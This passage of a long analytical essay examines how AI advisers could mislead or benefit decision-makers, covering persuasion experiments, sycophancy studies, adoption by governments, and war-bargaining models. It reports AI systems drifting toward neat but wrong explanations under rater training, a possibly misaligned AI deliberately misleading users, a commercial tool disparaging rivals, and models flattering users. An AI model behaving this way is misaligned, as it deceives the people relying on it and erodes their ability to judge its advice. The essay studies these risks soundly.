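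One risk is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Suppose developers train an AI to explain difficult ideas, using ratings from readers. If readers prefer a neat wrong explanation to an awkward correct one 60% of the time, each round of training makes the AI's explanations neater and less correct, while its ratings improve. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI having aims of its own, though a misaligned AI could also mislead people deliberately wherever they can't check its answers. Forethought worries that such errors could lead people to hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to deny moral standing to ones that are.

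The other risk is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool can keep a reputation it doesn't deserve. An organisation with an agenda might build a supposedly neutral adviser to spread its views. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will become popular first, and that its owner's commercial interests will lead it to praise itself and criticise its rivals. If a ministry asks this tool whether to buy a better one, it may argue persuasively against the purchase.

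These risks vary with the task. Forecasting tools can build a track record that anyone can inspect, so Forethought worries less about hidden error there. It sees lock-in as the main danger for tools that judge what is misinformation, because whoever runs a widely trusted one has enormous influence. It worries most about hidden error in conceptual research, where people struggle to tell ideas that clarify from ideas that only feel satisfying.

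In another article, Forethought argues that early mistakes could grow, because people with bad sources and tools are less able to recognise better ones and switch to them. Cults keep members by cutting them off from doubting relatives, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds another feedback loop, because the output of today's models becomes training data for later ones. In the past, distorting a whole society's beliefs required many people's help, and their reluctance made this harder, but AI could do their work.

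The argument is plausible, but Forethought supports it with history and reasoning, not with measurements of AI tools. It also acknowledges that people are not infinitely suggestible and that facts can expose false beliefs. Bad advice about next year's budget will be exposed within a year, but bad advice about digital minds may be exposed far too late or never.

### Questions with no agreed test

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, illustrates the problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* by comparing AI philosophy to AI-generated images of hands. When he wrote, AI could paint beautiful landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. He expected developers to solve that eventually because anyone can spot a bad hand at a glance, anatomy is well understood, and it is easy to photograph more hands for training.

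Philosophy has the same handicaps without these advantages. Good examples are scarce and can't be produced quickly, and much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful. People don't fully understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, and they can't easily see whether an AI is getting better at it. In a later comment, Wei Dai noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands. That fits his argument, since he would expect AI to improve where people can see the faults.

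He cares about this because he thinks philosophy may be a slow, general-purpose way of solving problems, as he describes it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Machine-learning systems tend to extrapolate almost at random when given something unlike their training data, but people can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and reason about it. The transition to advanced AI will raise many unfamiliar questions, such as whether insects or learning algorithms matter morally.

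One reader replied that people would easily notice an AI that was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. If the problem is that bad philosophy can look good, the reader added, so can bad economic policy, and researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding AI for honest answers. Wei Dai answered that societies can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but people who gain the power to fix their values permanently may not recover from a philosophical mistake. He also worries that people wouldn't know how to resist bad arguments from AI that developers have optimised for persuasion. He said he was pretty uncertain about many of the reader's other questions, and that this uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk.

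The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. People notice a bad mathematician because proofs fail, but they would have to judge a philosopher by how convincing the arguments seem. The reply therefore works only if people find good arguments more convincing than bad ones.

### What happens when AI argues

Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran four experiments on how convincing AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted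 with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. Some had qualified through a tournament that started with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

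| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still outperformed them. Its lead disappeared when the researchers held it to about 50 words a message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, as the debaters did.

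In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21p, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, against about 12 when limited. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people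 feeling that they had learned a lot.

An earlier experiment shows how developers could make matters worse without meaning to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Open models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate when a second model picked, from at least 12 draft replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind.

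However, when the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, so an AI that makes many accurate claims might be just as convincing. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser wouldn't have. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and it had no detectable effect on a new donation. But a minister who consults the same adviser daily is in a different position, and the team says nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

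The most important finding for advice is that feeling convinced or well informed is a poor guide to whether the adviser was right. This undermines user ratings as a way to train advisers and popularity as a way to choose between them. It also complicates Delaney's remedy. An AI that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes has given plenty of reasons, but nobody can check one about every 23 seconds. Reasons protect people only if there are few enough to check and somebody checks them.

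### Track records, audits and better training

Since people can't rely on their impressions, they need outside evidence, and the strongest kind available is a published record of past forecasts. Forethought suggests extending this record by training models only on data from before a certain date. A model trained on data from before 1990 could forecast the next 20 years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. This would help most with long-range questions, although the past may be a poor guide to a world that AI is changing quickly.

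A good record on questions people can check can also lead them to trust an AI too much on questions they can't. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on forecasts, which people can score, and 60% of the time on ethical questions, which they can't, while a minister alone is right 70% of the time on both. She does better by following the AI's forecasts. If its record leads her to follow its ethical advice too, she will be right less often on ethics and won't find out, because nobody can score those answers.

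For tools without scores, Forethought recommends open designs that outsiders can audit, so people who disagree about a tool can examine how it reached its answers. Forethought's earlier article, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, gives the example of an independent organisation that evaluates the truthfulness of popular AI systems. Testing tools costs less than building them, so groups with good motives and little money could do it. Audits can catch a tool that favours its owner or invents its sources. They are much less useful against epistemic misalignment, because auditors who share the users' blind spots will approve the same neat but wrong explanation.

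Refusing to build tools until these problems are solved is also risky, because some tool will come first anyway. Forethought warns that if the people who worry about lock-in don't build tools, others will get the early trust.

The most ambitious remedy is to train AI so that better performance means truer answers. Forethought hopes for some form of self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against itself, as game-playing programs do. A game's rules determine who won, but if another AI has to judge who won a philosophical argument, the judge's errors could grow from one round to the next. Forethought acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have a solution.

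The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, and puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that evolution never selected people for philosophical insight, yet they have some. He describes two ways to get more of it from AI:

- **A ladder of judges.** Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best of those systems grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as readers of a great philosopher do.
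- **Testing methods where answers exist.** Carl Shulman's proposal is to train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Researchers would see which system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the uncheckable questions to it.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that either could fail. The ladder might end with a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian who never agree, and the reasoning that works best in forecasting might not work in ethics, where the answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The persuasion experiments also cast doubt on the ladder's first rung, because participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Philosophers with weeks to study an argument should do better than volunteers with 14 minutes, but nobody knows how much better, or for how many rungs.

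Until one of these methods works, how far people follow advice they can't check should depend partly on how easily they can undo the result. A government can try an AI's idea for a tax and repeal it two years later. It has much more reason to reject an AI's argument for granting digital beings a permanent share of political power, however good the argument sounds. But refusing isn't always safe, because if those beings can suffer, waiting leaves them without protection.

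## Who gains more from AI advice, the cautious or the reckless?

A government that refuses to act on advice it can't check may lose ground to a rival that acts on the same advice without checking. The spread of AI judgment could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether cautious or reckless actors make better use of it. A reckless actor is a person, company or government, possibly a very skilful one, that puts others in serious danger to get what it wants, or to get it sooner, while a cautious actor gives up some speed or gain to avoid that.

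### Why wisdom tools might favour careful people

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. Chris Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024) suggests that AI companies should aim instead for a "wisdom explosion", in which wiser people build better AI tools and better tools make people wiser. The people and tools might be spread across several cooperating organisations. Leong thinks this process could feed itself because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad.

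Leong believes that the pursuit of raw capability favours reckless actors, who gain resources by racing ahead while careful ones take time to work out what to do. He expects wisdom tools to favour the careful, for several reasons:

- Reckless people are less likely to want wisdom tools, especially if they could put the same effort into more exciting capabilities.
- They would be worse at building them. The people who run the system are part of it, so a foolish team would need more time or a more capable model.
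- They would be less likely to know what to do with a wisdom tool once they had one. Leong admits that this is less true of very capable AI, which could suggest the right questions, although its users might ignore it.
- If they did use the tool, it might show them how foolish they had been. They could then delete it, hand it to someone more responsible, or become more careful themselves.
- Careful people could use their own tools to win over reckless ones by honest persuasion.

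The first four claims work like a series of filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 reckless companies. Forty want a wisdom tool, half of those manage to build one, half of the builders use it well, and a fifth of those good users stop being reckless. Eight reckless companies then end up stronger. If companies can subscribe to a good adviser instead of building one, the number rises to 16. For general advice, the need to build a tool has nearly disappeared. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026).

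Leong's essay is an outline and offers no evidence for these claims. It also sorts actors into "responsible & wise" and "irresponsible & unwise", although he acknowledges that responsibility and wisdom don't always go together. His argument is weakest for actors who have one without the other. For example, a patient fraudster who plans years ahead, avoids big mistakes and takes good advice is wise in Cotton-Barratt's sense. He would want a wisdom tool, know what to ask it, and see nothing foolish in his plans.

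### If only the careful stop to think

Even if Leong is right that reckless people won't want the tools, Tomasik's warning about selective reflectiveness still applies, because the careful people who use them may fall behind.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company wins and 30% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20%. An AI adviser could cut the careful company's figure to 2%, but consulting it takes time. If the careful company's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, the overall risk drops to 18.8%. If it falls to 30%, the overall risk rises to 21.6%, higher than without the adviser. The break-even chance is about 36%. Whether the adviser makes disaster less likely therefore depends on how much time the advice takes as well as how good it is.

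Tomasik did not think this problem was decisive. He considered a case in which the United States slowed its technology and China did not, and guessed that the harm from China gaining influence would be very small compared with the benefit of slower progress worldwide. He argued that most non-military technology crosses borders anyway, and that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so other countries would feel less pressure if it slowed down. His reasoning is less reassuring if whoever builds advanced AI first gains a lasting advantage.

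Tomasik also describes how wisdom can hurt one side even when both sides receive it. In his example, one Stone Age tribe wants to leave nature untouched and another wants to develop the land. If both stay ignorant, the first tribe gets its way by default. If both become wiser, the second can start building, and the first may be worse off even if it gained more wisdom. He thinks such cases are exceptions, because wiser tribes are also better at striking a deal, such as modest development with some land set aside.

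Equal gains can also favour whichever side is larger. In another of Tomasik's examples, ten people support a project and one opposes it. If education makes both groups a hundred times larger, the gap between them grows from nine people to 900. His example concerned shelters for surviving disasters, but the arithmetic applies wherever the absolute difference in effort matters. If ten AI companies favour speed for every one that favours restraint, an adviser that helps them all equally could add far more effort towards speed than towards restraint.

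Some people can do harm without becoming stronger than everyone else. A group that wants to release a pathogen, for example, only has to become good enough to succeed. An AI adviser could therefore help careful people twice as much as it helps this group and still make an attack more likely.

### A field experiment with Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on who benefits from AI advice. It reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, with a median age of 26, who ran businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. The researchers gave 322 of them a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which hardly anyone used. Everyone reported revenue and profit in three surveys before the experiment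 and four in the two months or so after it began.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been in the weaker half beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. After correction for the number of tests, the evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09).

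The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different suggestions from the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. The weaker owners tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which could raise costs or reduce income. The stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the messages and surveys, so it is less certain than the effect on performance.

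The experiment supports Leong's claim that people with poor judgment use advice badly, though for a somewhat different reason. Leong expected them not to know what to do with the tool, and suggested that a more capable system could help by telling them what to ask. In the experiment, the weaker owners' problem was choosing which suggestions to follow, not what to ask. They chose badly even though Otis and colleagues had warned them that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which to follow.

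In other workplaces the pattern is reversed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made weaker customer-service staff at Alibaba faster and better, while the best workers' service got worse. The best workers trusted and used the assistant less, so blind trust probably didn't cause their decline. The assistant seems to have disrupted how they handled several chats at once. More generally, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) concludes from the research so far that AI often narrows the gap between workers in similar jobs, though results vary by task.

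Otis and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Earlier experiments mostly used well-defined tasks, where the AI's suggestions were nearly all helpful or nearly all harmful, so the user's judgment mattered little. Someone running a business gets a mixture of good and bad suggestions and has to choose between them. Advice on treaties or on when to release an AI model is more like business advice.

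But the advantage of good judgment may shrink as AI improves. Suppose that following a good suggestion raises a company's profit by 10% and following a bad one lowers it by 10%. A discerning manager is four times as likely to follow a good suggestion as a bad one, while a careless manager picks at random.

| Share of the AI's suggestions that are good | Average gain for the discerning manager | Average gain for the careless manager |
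|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 8% |

The discerning manager still leads in the second row, but by 1.5 points instead of 6. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If they also give much better strategic advice, careless users could gain nearly as much as discerning ones. Improving AI judgment would therefore tend to weaken one of the main reasons for expecting such improvements to favour careful people.

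The Kenyan result also concerns skill. Otis and colleagues divided the owners by past revenue and profit and didn't measure how much risk they imposed on others, so a ruthless trader with high profits would have been in the stronger half. Checking AI's answers does seem to help. A review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), describes research in which entrepreneurs avoided trusting AI too much by verifying its evidence, considering other scenarios and comparing its answers with established methods. Cautious people probably do more of this, but so do careful people who intend to harm others.

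If reckless people use AI advice badly, that doesn't always make others safer. A milk seller who follows a poor suggestion loses some customers, but if a reckless laboratory follows a poor suggestion about how to store a virus, its neighbours could suffer most of the harm.

### Would an adviser make reckless people think again?

Leong's most hopeful claim is that wise advice might change reckless people's minds. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* expresses a similar hope, that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people that an intelligence explosion was dangerous. For this to happen, the adviser must tell users when they are wrong, but current AI systems often agree with users or flatter them instead, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

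Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. The models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer was at fault in every post, but the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases.

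Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either flattered them or told them they were at fault. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with an AI that the researchers had made either flattering or not. Participants then gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how the flattered group's average differed from the other group's.

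| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The flattered participants also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why participants felt less need to apologise. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually apologised. They also concerned quarrels between friends or relatives, which have much lower stakes than decisions about AI policy.

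The results still count against Leong's claim. A reckless person most needs to hear how a plan could hurt others, and the flattering AI tended to leave that out. People also liked that AI better, so a reckless leader choosing between two advisers might well choose the worse one. Flattery affected all sorts of participants about equally, so cautious people aren't immune, but it probably affects cautious and reckless people in different ways. A nervous official who asks whether a plan is too dangerous may hear that her worries are reasonable, while a reckless one who asks for help with the same plan may hear that it is bold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which short conversations with flattering AI made people's opinions more extreme and more certain.

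Long use may also change whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to three weeks of conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group with no AI. The flattered group still preferred asking friends and family to asking AI, but by 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale than the neutral group did. This small effect seemed to come mainly from feeling understood. A leader whose preferences shifted in the same way would hear less from colleagues willing to disagree.

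However, people don't simply do what AI advises. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic, and donations were about the same in all three groups. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, most people moved their investments in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their first judgment. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns for a given amount of risk.

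Reckless people may give advice even less weight. Research summarised in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people accept less advice when they are confident in their first judgment, and reckless people are often confident. But reckless people also have more room to improve. Suppose an adviser tells two companies to accept no more than a 2% chance of a serious accident. A cautious company that had planned to accept 4% moves halfway to the recommendation, to 3%. A reckless one that had planned to accept 10% moves a fifth of the way, to 8.4%. The reckless company cuts its risk by 1.6 points and the cautious one by 1 point, even though the cautious one gave the advice much more weight.

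This works only if the reckless company would like to be safer. Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, is enthusiastic about AI that does strategic analysis, but he thinks major bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness. An AI adviser has a better chance of persuading someone who is reckless out of ignorance, particularly if it explains itself well. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice from AI when the AI justified it badly.

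### Who is adopting AI fastest?

Cautious people gain nothing from AI advice until they start using it. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob argued that the US government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. She blamed scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and weak incentives for officials, who take a risk by trying something new and gain little if it works.

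Federal use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably explain some of that growth. Large agencies accounted for 76% of the uses, while 11 small agencies reported only 60 between them. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Gallup also finds in its surveys of workers that government employees are rapidly taking up AI but remain behind leading private industries.

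Many of the federal uses are back-office tasks, so the totals are weak evidence of how many officials ask AI for strategic advice. But Brookings lists a risk-averse culture among the causes of slow adoption, which fits Tomasik's warning better than Leong's hope. Agencies aren't uniformly careful, though. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

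The military is the exception within government. Vaintrob reported that the Department of Defense held between 70% and 90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the department used Anthropic's Claude, through the contractor Palantir, to help with its attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Some military planners are more cautious than others, but they have a stronger motive than most officials to seek strategic advantage, and more money to spend on it.

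AI companies are probably the furthest ahead in using AI, as Anthropic's heavy use of Claude in its own research suggests. They use their own models first and have staff who know how to use them well. Vaintrob expects early access and market pressure to widen the gap between companies and the government. Even a constant delay can widen the gap. If AI doubles in ability every six months and an agency is always a year behind, a company's tools are always four times as capable as the agency's. If the agency's tools start at 1 unit of ability, the company's lead grows from 3 units to 12 in a year.

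It is less clear how much bodies that test AI for safety would gain from AI advice. Many are small public organisations and probably have the same trouble with hiring and purchasing as other small agencies, but their work may attract more technical people and give them early access to new models. Vaintrob wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards in the United States, to have enough resources to test new AI systems rapidly. If safety bodies fall behind the companies they examine, the companies' AI advisers could find gaps in a test faster than the safety bodies' AI advisers could close them.

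Criminals' use of AI is even harder to measure because they don't report it. They have no procurement rules to follow, and a gang that sends fraudulent messages learns within days whether a suggestion worked. Hedge funds were quick to buy AI forecasts for a similar reason. Fast feedback lets these users sort good suggestions from bad, which the weaker Kenyan owners seemed unable to do. But a gang that wants money quickly doesn't need much advice about avoiding disasters in ten years, so criminals may have less use for AI wisdom than for AI that writes convincing messages.

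Governments should not necessarily adopt AI as fast as they can. Vaintrob thinks slow adoption now could lead to rushed adoption later, with a crisis pushing agencies to install powerful systems with little testing. But she also warns that whoever controls a government's AI could influence its decisions, and that other countries might see its adoption as a threat and speed up their own. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum still thought she said too little in *The AI Adoption Gap* about the downsides, including the government's dependence on AI.

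### When advice favours the careful

Careful people are most likely to gain an advantage if they adopt good AI advisers before the pressure to rush arrives. Many of Vaintrob's recommendations would make adoption quicker and safer, such as hiring technical staff, letting one agency reuse another's approval of a tool, and preparing teams of AI experts to help in an emergency. Restricting the strongest advisers to trusted users would also favour careful people, if governments or companies could identify them, but it would give those users a good deal of power over everyone else.

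The advice people get from AI also depends on what they ask. A company that asks an AI how to launch a product by March will get a better plan for launching by March. If it asks what would make it regret launching in March, the same AI might find a reason to wait. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that the advice people received from AI varied with their gender, financial knowledge and experience with AI, partly because of what they wrote and partly because the models responded differently to otherwise identical requests. It concludes that users' limitations will probably keep limiting the quality of the advice even as the models improve. An AI adviser could reduce this problem by bringing up whether to launch even when the company asks only how.

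Whether an AI adviser warns about harm to others depends on the people who set it up. Otis and colleagues instructed their Kenyan adviser to improve "business performance and profitability" and to discuss only business topics, which was sensible for helping a milk seller. A company that gave similar instructions to a much stronger adviser would get excellent plans and could get good advice about its own mistakes, but it would hear little about the people those plans might harm.

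Most people use an AI adviser set up by one of a few developers, who decide how often it disagrees with users. Cheng and colleagues think developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it keeps people coming back. A developer willing to lose some customers could make its assistant warn users about serious risks to other people, even when they hadn't asked. That would reach careless people who would never have looked for a wisdom tool. It would do much less to restrain a determined company that runs its own copy of a model, since the company could instruct the model to stop objecting.

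## Does better forecasting prevent conflict between rivals or cause it?

Two governments can go to war with each other even when both are careful and have honest advisers. Better forecasts can remove one common reason for such wars, but they can also create a new one.

### Why governments fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things both sides want, so both would usually do better to agree on the division the war would have produced, without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments so often fail to do that. His answer is now the standard starting point for political scientists who study war as bargaining.

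Suppose two governments, A and B, dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, the winner takes all the territory, and each side loses *c* by fighting. A can expect *p* − *c* from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*. Any peaceful split that gives A more than *p* − *c* and less than *p* + *c* is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever both sides lose something by fighting, unless leaders enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Fearon thinks few leaders have enjoyed this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

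Three things can stop governments from settling inside the range:

- **Private information.** One side knows something about its own strength or intentions that its rival doesn't, and has a reason to lie about it.
- **A commitment problem.** A deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.
- **An indivisible stake.** Some prizes are hard to split. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, since governments can usually pay each other or trade concessions on something else.

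Fearon asks why sensible governments might fight. He acknowledges that leaders can be irrational, or can profit from wars while their citizens suffer, but he sets those causes aside. His account is useful here because an AI adviser might correct leaders' irrationality and still leave in place the three causes Fearon identifies.

### When a shared forecast prevents a war

Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.75, B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. A won't accept less than 0.65 of the territory. B expects to get 0.4 by fighting, so it won't leave A more than 0.6. No split satisfies both, so they fight.

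Now suppose both sides trust a forecast that gives A a 0.6 chance of winning. A will accept any share above 0.5, B will concede any share up to 0.7, and both prefer any split in between to war.

In this example, war happens when the gap between the two estimates is bigger than the two sides' combined costs. The gap was 0.25 and the costs were 0.2, so a forecast that narrowed the gap to 0.15 would have prevented war. The forecast doesn't have to be right. If A's true chance were 0.3 and both sides believed 0.6, they would still settle. Accuracy matters mostly because it gives two rivals who don't trust each other a reason to believe the same number.

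Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia saw no need to make real concessions to a weaker power. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But it couldn't persuade the Russians by telling them this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

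A good AI forecaster would have helped only partly in 1904, since much of what mattered was secret. But rivals also disagree because their analysts draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and AI could do a lot to reduce that kind of disagreement. Fearon suspects that it may matter more than military secrets. He argues that if secrets were often decisive, we should see leaders in a crisis concluding that a stubborn rival is stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear example of this.

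AI tools could also uncover some of the secrets. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that takes any reported statement or action, searches public records and news, and lists the likely motives behind it. Forethought admits that the relevant facts are often best hidden in the situations where the tool would help most, and that organisations would start choosing what to reveal with the tool in mind. It thinks the tool would still do more good than harm, but isn't confident.

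A government's willingness to fight is harder to uncover than its weapons. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but a bluffing government would have said the same thing. In Fearon's model, an announcement like this, which requires no sacrifice, changes neither the rival's demands nor the risk of war. Mobilising troops is more believable because it does require sacrifice, but it can also start the war it was meant to prevent.

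A better forecast can create a disagreement if only one side has it. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, and A's intelligence service then builds a forecaster that correctly puts it at 0.85. A now wants at least 0.75, and B still offers at most 0.7. A could show B the forecast, but B would suspect a trick, and the forecast might give away the plan behind it. Forethought thinks such tools are most likely to be beneficial if they are widely distributed, and this example illustrates one reason why.

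False confidence can do the same damage. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's forces makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. He finds that leaders are most prone to unjustified certainty when they leave diplomats out of the assessment or have no combat experience. AI forecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions such as prices and elections, so a minister could easily put too much trust in an AI forecast about a war.

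### When an accurate forecast starts one

Suppose instead that A and B agree about everything. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, and both know from an accurate forecast that it will drop to 0.2 next year and stay there. The territory yields 1 a year, and each government values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Fighting costs each side 0.1 a year.

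If A fights now, it can expect (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5.0.

If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it this year is the whole territory, worth 1. From next year, B would fight rather than leave A more than 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 to A, so A attacks. The accurate forecast causes this war, because without it A would have expected to keep 0.6 a year indefinitely, worth 6.0, and would have had no reason to fight.

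Peace is worth at most 3.7 to A. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the declining side only what it could get by fighting. Here that would be 0.1 a year, and peace would be worth 1.9.

Both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4, which would give A 6.0 and B 4.0, than with war, which gives them 5.0 and 3.0. B would promise that split today, but A knows that B will be strong enough to demand more by next year and that nobody can hold B to its promise. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position attacks because it expects a bad peace, not because it expects an invasion. He reads the 1991 war over Kuwait partly this way, since Iraq was never going to invade the United States but might have gained great leverage over the price of oil.

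German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army was growing too fast for them. Fearon thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war, but that it took other causes to bring about the First World War. He notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If A's chance falls by the same 0.4 but over eight years, it drops by 0.05 a year. Fighting now is worth 5.0 to A, and fighting next year would be worth 4.5, or 4.05 in today's terms. B can make up the difference of 0.95 by leaving A nearly the whole territory this year, then making somewhat smaller concessions each year after that. B can't make up for a sudden drop this way, because one year's income is never worth more than 1. If AI squeezes decades of technological change into a few years, declines that would have been slow enough for rivals to negotiate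 a settlement would become sudden.

An early forecast at least gives both sides time to look for a remedy. The rising side can give away or limit some of the source of its new strength, and may prefer that to being attacked. European powers in earlier centuries did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. The agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would work similarly, provided that the winner shared control of the technology and not just its income, because it could later break a promise to share income.

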